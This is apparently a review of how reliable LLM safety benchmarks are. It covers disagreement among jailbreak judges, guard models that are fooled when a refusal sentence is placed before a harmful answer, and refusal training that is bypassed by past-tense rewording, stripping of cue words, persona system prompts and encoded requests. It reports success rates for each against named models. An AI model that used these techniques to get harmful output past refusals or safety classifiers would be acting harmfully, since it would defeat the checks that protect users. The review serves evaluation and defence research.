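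The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave nearly every model a rate close to 100% on the other prompt sets too, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the analyses that depend on differences between models. The other four scorers still differ by more than 30 points on identical answers.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped either a benchmark's scorer or its prompts and held the other fixed. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when they swapped the scorer and 0.099 when they swapped the prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and they call the comparison suggestive, not conclusive. The difference was largest for the abliterated and specialised models and smaller for the ordinary instruction-tuned ones. This makes sense because nearly all judges agree about a plain refusal. It also suggests that the choice of judge could matter more under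 a distribution shift than on direct requests, if the shift produces more answers that are neither plain refusals nor full compliance.

Model rankings were stable only at the two ends. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated variants always ranked among the four least safe. In between, a fine-tuned finance model ranged over nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one ranged over six each. These ranges reflect changes in both prompt set and scorer, so the judge accounts for only part of the movement. But they are a problem for the order claim even before anyone applies a distribution shift, particularly for people choosing between fine-tuned open-weight models.

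The study also tested construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If two benchmarks both measure privacy risks, each one's privacy ranking of models should match the other's privacy ranking more closely than it matches its own rankings on other categories. Four of ten harm categories passed this test: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. Fraud passed by the most, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between categories within a benchmark. The other three passed by less than 0.01. Three more categories failed by less than 0.03, and with 13 models all seven results are practically ties.

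The remaining three failed clearly. For privacy, the correlation was 0.29 between benchmarks and 0.69 within them, and results were similar for political campaigning and for hate, harassment and violence. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as explanations of how a data breach exposes people, or refusals that went on to discuss the topic.

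### Separating the rubric from the model

Each scorer in that study combines a rubric with a judge model, so the results do not show which of the two matters more. Other researchers have changed one at a time.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept the judge model fixed and changed the written policy it applied to records of AI agents' actions. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, almost all from unsafe to safe. A good judge should respond this way, but policy rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs.

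Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judge models the same rubric and the same 900 answers. The answers were Qwen2.5 7B's responses to 100 harmful requests, each disguised in nine ways. The judges could label an answer as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. Three judges with 8 or 9 billion parameters caused most of this spread by labelling compliant answers as evasion, but the other five judges' shares still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8%.

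Llama 3.1 8B judged a second set of 900 answers, written by Gemma 3 12B, and labelled none of them as compliant. It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the answers, because most were clear refusals. Human annotators labelled a small sample and found about 28% compliance, twice the reference judge's figure, so Llama was probably wrong and not merely strict.

Llama 3.1 8B's errors also depended on how the request was disguised. In the first set, the reference judge labelled 45 answers to past-tense requests and 26 answers to requests framed as fiction as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B labelled three of the 45 as compliant and none of the 26. Bin Safi tested only single-word verdicts under this four-way rubric, and a rubric without an evasion label might not have the same problem.

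### Judges face distribution shift too

A judge's accuracy can fall when the answers differ from those its developers checked it on. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that developers first checked judges including HarmBench's classifier on 600 human-labelled samples, with only light tests of robustness.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, under the conditions of an adversarial test. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, both directly and with four automated attacks. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT's judge then served as a filter, and people labelled only answers that it had scored above 0.5. They rated each from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled answers, only 1,437 were harmful, or 22%. (The paper's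 text attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, the four judges were on average right only slightly more often than a coin flip. Accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. For example, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model. Moving the threshold did not help much. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

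This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the filter removed the plain refusals, which are easy to label. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests, and a judge labels all the refusals correctly but only half of the other 100 answers. The judge is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the answers that determine the attack success rate. Some of the disagreement may also come from differing definitions, since the human labellers counted partial or factually wrong help as harmful.

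Judges did much better in a different sample. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 human-labelled answers that included refusals. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of them and StrongREJECT's rubric on 89.5%. On another 330 answers, none of them refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with the labels on 93.0%. Only 73 of those 330 were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. All 330 came from GPT-4o mini, whose answers are probably easier to read than those of a very small model under attack.

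A judge can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge flags it along with four harmless ones. The judge is right about 99.6% of the answers, but four of its five flags are false alarms. Attacks that make thousands of attempts per request can easily produce this situation. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

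The researchers recommend three changes: collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct), and choosing requests that judges handle more reliably. On the 41 best-judged requests, the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. The precision correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false alarms but does not add back harmful answers that the judge missed. The researchers could not count these missed answers because nobody labelled the answers that the filter had rejected. Keeping only easily judged requests also has a drawback, because a model may be less robust on the ones left out.

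### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

One source of missed harm is the training data of guard models, classifiers that companies use to screen requests and answers and that researchers use as judges. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two such datasets in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat a refusal phrase as evidence of a safe answer, whatever comes after it.

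The researchers tested nine guard models by inserting a refusal sentence into harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences at the start of each of 282 harmful answers. For WildGuard 7B, trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of the three changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for three control sentences that contained no refusal. WildGuard had classified only 67.4% of the answers as harmful without an added sentence, so the refusal sentences removed more than half of its correct detections.

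Two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2 were far less affected, at 4.9% and 5.6%, close to their rates for the control sentences. The safe answers in Aegis2 include explanations and offers of other help as well as refusals. This fits the training-data explanation, though the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, showed the same weakness, and their smaller versions were generally more affected. Feng and colleagues also reduced the weakness without retraining by disabling a small part of each network, which lowered the average over seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

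General-purpose models that act as judges can be even more sensitive to refusal phrases. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) put a refusal sentence before harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged. The added sentence reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts from three small chat models, but only 0.4% of those from HarmBench's classifier. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that apologetic language alone could skew judges' preferences between two sources by up to 98%. A model that apologises and then helps could therefore rank as safer than one that gives the same help without apologising.

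### How judge error changes a robustness gap

Let u be the true failure rate, f the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful answers that it misses. The measured failure rate is

u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f.

With only two labels, the gap in failure rates between direct and shifted requests is the same size as the gap in refusal rates. Suppose the judge labels a share f of refusals as failures and a share m of failures as refusals. If f and m are the same in both conditions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). With f = 1% and m = 5%, a true rise in failures from 2% to 20% is measured as a rise from 2.9% to 19.8%, so the judge's errors barely change the gap.

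The judge's errors matter much more if they depend on the form of the request. If the judge misses 60% of harmful answers when requests are framed as fiction, the same true increase is measured as a rise from 2.9% to 8.8%, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 6. Miss rates can be higher than 60%, since Llama 3.1 8B missed 42 of Bin Safi's 45 past-tense cases by the reference judge's labels.

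Judge error can also create a gap. If the shifted requests produce incoherent answers, as sometimes happens in low-resource languages, a judge might flag 20% of the harmless answers as harmful. The measured failure rate could then rise from 2.9% to 21.5% while the true rate stayed at 2%, and the judge would account for the entire gap of almost 19 points.

Using different judges for the two scores makes this worse. Gao also compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. The precision and recall (the share of harmful answers that a judge catches) in that test imply that HarmBench's classifier flagged about 17% more answers than were actually harmful, while Qwen2.5 7B flagged fewer than a fifth as many. A baseline score from Qwen and a shifted score from the classifier would differ even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

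Researchers can check whether a judge's errors differ between conditions. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, had a person label 250 answers from four conditions and estimated how each attack success rate would change under human labels. The changes ranged from −3.4 to +7.2 points and did not reverse any of the main orderings, but one difference between conditions would change by 10.6 points. The result is therefore better evidence for the order of the conditions than for the size of the differences between them.

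### Stricter rubrics and human checks

Better judges can remove much of this error. In 2024, Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A keyword match overrated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT's rubric by only 0.012. The keyword match also tended to rank jailbreak methods in the opposite order to people, with a correlation of −0.39, while the rubric's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.85.

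Structured procedures also did better in Mu's newer comparison of six judges. The best judge, JADES, divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched 92.3% of the human labels in the first set and 95.2% in the second. Its developers built the first set, but it also had the highest agreement on the second.

Strict rubrics mainly prevent false alarms, so they can miss more harmful answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer complies with the request, is relevant to the attacker's goal and contains at least half of the harmful content listed for that request. Compared with 600 human labels, this procedure wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. The miss rates for the two models with many successful jailbreaks were 24.7% and 23.0%,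 so the errors hardly affect a comparison between them. Miss rates varied more by topic, from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology, so comparisons between topics are less reliable.

Human checks are most useful if they cover both the direct and the shifted answers, since a judge's error rate may differ between the two. Bin Safi also proposes publishing how often each judge used each label, a check that requires no human labeling. If a judge labeled zero answers compliant and 180 evasive, readers would have reason to look at the 180.

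People do not always agree either. When two of Bin Safi's annotators labelled the same answers, they agreed on 85% in one set and 79% in the other. Human labels matched the reference judge's on less than half of the answers it had labelled evasive. More labelling would give a better estimate of how often people disagree about such answers, but the developer still has to decide which of them count as failures.

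## Does refusal survive a change of wording?

Rewording a request in the same language is a small distribution shift, but it can sharply lower a high refusal rate. In 2024, changing the tense was enough to get several leading models to answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused.

### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as questions about the past. For example, a request for a way into a cinema without paying would become a question about how people used to do this. They tried 20 rewordings of each request, sampling a new answer each time, and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 answers was unsafe. The table shows attack success rates for the eight main models, as judged by GPT-4 in the first three columns of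 figures and by Llama 3 70B in the last.

| Model | Direct | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
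| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

Scores on direct requests did not predict how often these models would refuse the same requests in the past tense. Six of the models answered at most 1 direct request in 100, but they answered between 27 and 88 in 100 when each request was tried up to 20 times in the past tense.

The 88% attack success rate against GPT-4o reflects both rewording and repeated tries. Direct requests succeeded 1% of the time and a single past-tense rewording succeeded 57% of the time, so rewording alone added 56 points. Trying again with further rewordings added the other 31. If every request had had the same 57% chance of success on each try, 20 tries would almost certainly have been enough for all 100 requests. All 20 tries failed on 12 requests, so the chance of success must have been much lower for some requests than for others.

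Some of the increase may be judge error, which adds up over repeated tries. Wrongly flagging 1.6% of harmless answers would be enough to produce the whole 27% for Llama 3 8B. The second judge gave 9% for the same model, so this possibility should be taken seriously. Judge error cannot explain the result for GPT-4o, because the judge would have to be wrong about more than half of the answers when each request is tried only once.

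The future-tense rewordings are a control, because they used the same rewriting model and the same number of tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all of the effect was specific to the past tense. GPT-4o also answered 61% of the requests when they were reworded in the future tense, so much of its weakness was to rewording in general.

A model's resistance to one kind of change did not reliably predict its resistance to another. Researchers had earlier used the automated attack GCG to produce strings of text that worked on a different model. When scored by the Llama judge, these strings succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. R2D2, which had extra training to withstand GCG, had the highest past-tense success rate of all the models when GPT-4 was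 the judge.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, did little better by this measure, at 84% and 78%. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the models' answers would be less useful to an attacker. For example, a model asked for a harmful article might give general information about how to write one. The filter that OpenAI had placed in front of these models blocked 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones.

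The past-tense weakness was easy to fix once researchers knew about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack success rate fell to 0% and over-refusal rose to 22%. At 30%, the model refused 61% of the harmless requests.

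The fine-tuned model refused past-tense requests that were not in its training data, so the training carried over from one set of requests to another. The test measured only the past tense, though. A developer who trained a model this way could report a perfect score on a past-tense benchmark while other rewordings still worked. (With 50 test requests, even that score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7%.)

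### Retests since 2024

Newer work confirms the effect on the older models, though it appears smaller. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, Hajizadeh (2026) tried each of 50 AdvBench requests once in the past tense and counted a success only if two judges agreed. The success rate rose from 0% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 22% for GPT-4o mini. These results are not directly comparable with the original 57%, which came from different requests and a different judging rule. Such discrepancies are common. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers could not reproduce some published attack success rates, and it notes that papers set different thresholds for success.

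OpenAI (2025) tested two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found them less resistant to jailbreaks overall than its own o3 and o4-mini. They were particularly vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Both Claude models refused a direct question about promoting racism but gave detailed historical information when asked which tactics had worked in the past. A historian might ask the same thing, so it is debatable whether this answer is a failure. OpenAI's main metric in this test averages over the most harmful 10% of attempts, so it is closer to a worst case than to an attack success rate. In one scenario, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for errors by its automatic grader.

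Average attack success rates are much lower on more recent models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4 for single-message attacks, rising to 11.16% and 24.68% over several turns. Across all the models tested, the remaining single-message weaknesses were concentrated in a few procedures, including soft paraphrase. A model can have a low average and still be seriously vulnerable to one procedure. If one of 40 attack procedures always worked and the others never did, the average success rate would be 2.5%.

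### Removing the cue words

Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggested that requests on these topics contain telling words that remain in any tense. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined how much benchmarks depend on such words. They found that "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught" are among the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, and they argue that even unskilled criminals rarely write this way. This claim is plausible, but their audit does not test it, because it compares the two datasets with school maths problems rather than messages from real attackers.

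Golchin and Wetter's audit gives firmer evidence that the requests repeat each other. They used a language model to score the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of maths problems. HarmBench was much more varied, with 16% duplicates at 0.85. Merging AdvBench requests that scored above 0.9 left 207. A perfect score on 207 independent requests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.4%, compared with the 0.57% that Kaur calculated for 520.

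Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite these requests and the 200 standard ones in HarmBench. It replaced loaded words with neutral or descriptive ones and moved the requests into invented settings, such as the world of a game, while keeping their purpose and details. The table shows how often ten models gave harmful answers before and after a single rewrite.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
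|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
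| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Mean | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

The mean on StrongREJECT, which Golchin and Wetter had not used to design the method, rose from 3.5% to 88.1%. These models are mostly newer than those in the past-tense study, and the effect is larger even though each request had only one rewrite. Rewriting also narrowed the differences between models. On HarmBench, rates ranged from 0.5% to 36% for the original requests and from 70.5% to 89% for the rewritten ones. GPT-4o went from joint lowest to highest.

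### Is it still the same request?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse the requests in these datasets largely because of the cue words. Their result is strong evidence that refusal did not survive the rewriting, but weaker evidence about which part of the rewriting was responsible, because it changed more than the cue words. A fictional setting may weaken refusal by itself, and the rewritten requests can be several sentences long where the originals are one. Separating these effects would require testing two more versions of each request, one with neutral words in the real setting and one with the original words in a fictional setting.

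The researchers checked that the answers still served the original purpose. GPT-4o described the intended harm behind each original request. GPT-5.1 then rated whether each answer was unsafe with respect to that harm, and whether somebody could apply it in the real world with reasonable adjustments. An answer had to pass both tests to count, which rules out answers about something harmless. But GPT-5.1 had also written the reworded requests, so it could have connected answers to the original purpose when another reader would not. The second test also excluded very little, since about 99% of the unsafe answers on AdvBench and 98% on HarmBench passed it.

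Three human experts labelled 100 of the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on 90% of the answers for safety and 94% for practicality, but one label was far more common than the other, which makes high agreement easy to reach. The experts agreed with each other less often, at 82% for safety and 77% for practicality, averaged over pairs. These averages imply that one expert disagreed with the other two on 27 of the answers for safety and 34 for practicality. Judge error is still too small to explain the main result. If every disagreement with the majority were a false alarm by GPT-5.1, and no answer had a disagreement on both safety and practicality, the AdvBench figure would drop from 87.5% to a little over 70%.

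Other rewriting methods have lost much more of the request. Nguyen and colleagues tested one in which the model under attack itself rewrites the request over several rounds. They used 50 AdvBench requests and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A keyword check counted 88% of the 150 cases as successful attacks, but a larger Qwen model applying StrongREJECT's criteria rated only 23% as giving specific and convincing help. For Qwen3 8B, the two figures were 100% and 4%.

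A stronger rewriter may preserve more of the original request. When the larger Qwen model in the same study reworded the requests as attempts at persuasion, the two success rates were much closer, at 62% by keywords and 53% by StrongREJECT's criteria. But that model was both the rewriter and the judge, as GPT-5.1 was for Golchin and Wetter, and the success rate was only 7% according to a separate classifier. An independent judge would make both results easier to trust.

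Even if the answers are usable, the model should not necessarily have refused, because a game designer could send the rewritten request in good faith. If a developer's policy depends on what the user seems to want, the rewriting removed the evidence that would justify a refusal, but if it depends on what the answer would let somebody do, a detailed plan that works in the real world is a failure whatever the setting. OpenAI moved towards the second kind of policy when it changed from refusals to safe completions. Testing a model against either policy would require harmless requests in the same fictional settings, to show whether the model can tell them from harmful ones or would have to refuse both. All three datasets in this experiment contain only harmful requests.

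*DeflectBench* (2026) shows how a new framing can change what a good answer looks like. It tests four models with requests for fallacious arguments about 80 claims, in seven framings. Refusal rates depended little on the claim, averaging between 19.3% and 30.3% for each one, but heavily on the framing. When the request was for a personal attack on a named target, the models refused nearly all direct requests but almost none from a user who asked as a coach. However, between 89% and 99% of the answers to the coach labelled the fallacy as one. A labelled fallacy is a teaching example, so most of this difference in refusal probably doesn't reflect a difference in safety.

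### Public prompts and new ones

Developers can train on public benchmark prompts, deliberately or by accident. A model might then refuse the familiar wording of a request without having learned anything that carries over to new wordings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of this problem, called contamination, by having guard models screen 1,300 prompts from public collections, including JailbreakBench, and 145 new ones.

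Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard model on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. A sample of 145 has a margin of error of about 8 points, so these drops are too large to be due to chance.

The public and new sets have different proportions of harmless prompts, which distorts some of the other comparisons. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the new ones are. Llama Guard 3 8B lets nearly everything through, so it classifies most harmless prompts correctly, and its accuracy falls from 51.1% to 24.8% when most of them are gone. If it passed all ten harmless new prompts, Young's totals suggest that the share of harmful prompts it caught barely fell, from about 22% to 19%. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a fall from about 91% to 29%, which the different proportions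 don't explain.

Contamination is one explanation for Qwen3Guard's result, but the new prompts were also harder. More than half of them present the request as research or ordinary business. In one example, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a database. Whether that is an attack depends on who is asking, which a guard can't determine from the message alone. Together, the guards misclassified 96.8% of the business prompts, compared with 9% to 28% across the JailbreakBench categories. Young accepts that contamination is unproven and that the gap could come from the difference in style.

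Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B lost the least accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, 6.5 and 9.9 points, and Young suggests that they generalise better. But both also misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts and caught less than 60% of the harmful ones. Their drops may be small because they were already close to guessing on familiar prompts and had little accuracy to lose.

A cleaner test of contamination would use new requests in the same blunt style as the old ones, as ImageNetV2 did for images. If guards did much worse on those, familiarity with the published prompts would be the likely cause. If they did equally well, the drop would be due to the professional framing, and keeping the test prompts secret would not prevent it.

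### Paraphrases of harmless requests

Researchers who test models on harmful requests usually report how often refusal fails, but seldom whether it fails on the same requests each time. Models with equal scores can differ in how consistently they respond to different wordings of the same request.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this kind of inconsistency with harmless requests, for which every refusal is an error. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, and had about 10,000 prompts after filtering. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of these. Anonto and colleagues classed 40.9% of Mistral's refusals as severely inconsistent with its treatment of similar prompts, but only 0.4% of Qwen's.

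This measure is indirect. For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then calculated how much the refused and accepted prompts differed in the model's representations of the words, the probabilities it assigned to them, and the predictability of each prompt as a whole. A refusal counted as severe if the combined score was at least 0.75. The average score was 0.737 for Mistral, just below the threshold, and 0.670 for Qwen, well below it. The threshold therefore turns a modest difference in average scores into a hundredfold difference in severe refusals. Counting how many groups of paraphrases received both an answer and a refusal would be simpler and easier to interpret.

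The paraphrases may not all be equivalent either, since the similarity filter accepted scores as low as 0.60. Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by keyword. Their results support the claim that two models with the same refusal rate can differ quite a lot in which requests they refuse, but they do not show how large the difference would be for harmful requests.

### Irrelevant context

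The wording around a request can also change. Companies and users often give a model a role or tone in the system message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether such instructions affect refusal when they are unrelated to safety. They gave seven open-weight models five personalities, each based on one of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. They prepared three kinds of jailbreak against each model without a personality, then reused the exact attack text with each personality.

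Direct requests had a 0% success rate in every case, with or without a personality. The baseline score therefore predicted these refusals for these models under this shift. Jailbreak success rates were much less stable. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 2% of the time with no personality and 58% with the conscientious one, while another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. Park and colleagues used temperature 0, so random sampling did not cause these differences.

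In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities raised the attack's success rate above the default. If the default were no different from the personalities, it would have the highest of the six rates in about a sixth of the combinations, and some personality would beat it in the other 17 or 18. The count therefore does not show that personalities generally weaken refusal. It is still surprising, because the researchers had prepared the attacks against the default, which should have given it the highest rate more often.

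No personality was reliably safe or dangerous. The conscientious one raised the success of the three attacks on Llama 2 7B by 0, 4 and 56 points. More ordinary instructions had similar effects. Fifteen role descriptions of the kind users share changed a default success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 points, depending on the role. A company that adds its own system message to an open-weight model could therefore get a much higher or lower jailbreak rate than the published one, and rerunning the direct requests would not reveal the change.

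## Does refusal survive a change of encoding?

Encoding a request keeps its content but puts it in a form that safety training rarely covers. For example, the Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and Base64 is a standard code that turns any data into plain characters. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses Base64 to illustrate mismatched generalisation. Large models learn to follow Base64 instructions from the wide range of text in pretraining, but their refusal training probably contains no harmful requests in Base64, so they may comply with such requests.

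Testing this is harder than it looks, because a model that cannot read a code will not give harmful answers in it either.

### Understanding, compliance and competence

An encoded request leads to harm only if the model understands it, complies with it and answers competently. The risk is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(understands) × P(complies, if it understands) × P(answers competently, if it complies)

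Most benchmarks measure the whole product, not just the middle term that refusal training targets. SORRY-Bench includes requests rewritten in ASCII codes and the Caesar cipher, and Xie and colleagues count every answer without substantial help as a refusal. A model that replies with nonsense because it could not decode the request therefore gets the same score as one that understood and declined.

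Suppose two models each refuse 99% of direct requests and are then given the same requests in encoded form. The weaker model understands 5% of them, complies with 80% of those it understands, and answers competently in half of the cases where it complies, so it gives harmful answers to 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2% of the requests. The stronger model understands 95%, complies with 40% of those, and answers competently in 80% of the cases where it complies, which gives 30%. SORRY-Bench's rule counts the remaining responses as refusals, so the weaker model's refusal rate is 98% and the stronger model's is 70%, although the weaker model is twice as likely to comply with a request it understands. If the weaker model's next version matches the stronger model in understanding and competence but still complies with 80% of the requests it understands, its rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 61%.

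### Early results with codes

In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 32 harmful requests in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and GPT-4 to 34%, but this does not show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer. It refused only 6% of the requests, and its answers to the other 91% were unclear. It also failed on a harmless control request, which suggests that it could not follow the encoding. One of its three clear responses was harmful, about the same proportion as GPT-4's 11 out of 32, but three responses are too few to estimate how often GPT-3.5 Turbo would comply.

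In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) measured understanding separately from safety by having people check whether replies were natural and relevant. When requests about crime were written in ASCII codes, 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies passed this check, compared with 100% of GPT-4's. Of all replies, 37.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. Dividing these figures by the share of replies that passed gives roughly 78% and 68%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably no safer than GPT-4 when it understood the request.

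The codes may not have caused most of this effect. The test conversations also had a special framing and included examples of harmful answers. When the researchers kept a similar framing but used plain English, 70.9% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, slightly more than with ASCII codes.

Changing the encoding can also make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, the model trained to remove its safety tuning. Since Dolphin complies anyway, differences in its scores reflect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. The researchers noticed this drop in quality particularly with unusual encodings.

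*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) varied the difficulty of the code. Harmful answers peaked at intermediate difficulty. Models refused more often when the code was close to plain text, and they could not follow the hardest codes well enough to give useful answers. Within a model family, the more capable model had the higher peak.

### Which models can read codes now

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar threshold. Models refuse harmful requests when the code is easy enough, and the difficulty at which they stop refusing depends on the model. Some models also refuse in harder codes, replying in the code that they cannot help with making explosives and often offering to discuss their history instead. These models have clearly understood the request, so refusal can carry over to an unfamiliar encoding.

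Many open-weight models cannot yet be tested on whether refusal survives a change of encoding, because they cannot decode the text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, did not correctly decode any text from a Caesar cipher with a shift of 12. GPT-4o decoded 36% at best. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports no results for ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, because none of its models could decode it. It also leaves Llama 3.1 8B out of its Base64 test because the model could not decode Base64. This was the right decision, since the model's failure to decode the requests would have looked like almost perfect robustness. In that test, the two remaining models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, gave answers scoring above 0.3 on StrongREJECT's scale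 to about a fifth of 150 harmful requests.

Being unable to read a code is unlikely to protect future models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, was much better at decoding than the larger GPT-4o. The difference was greatest on a cipher that is rarer in training text than Caesar, which suggests that reasoning helps models with codes they have seldom seen. A developer's next model may therefore score worse on encoded requests than today's if it reasons better, even if its refusal training is just as good.

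### The same text in different tokens

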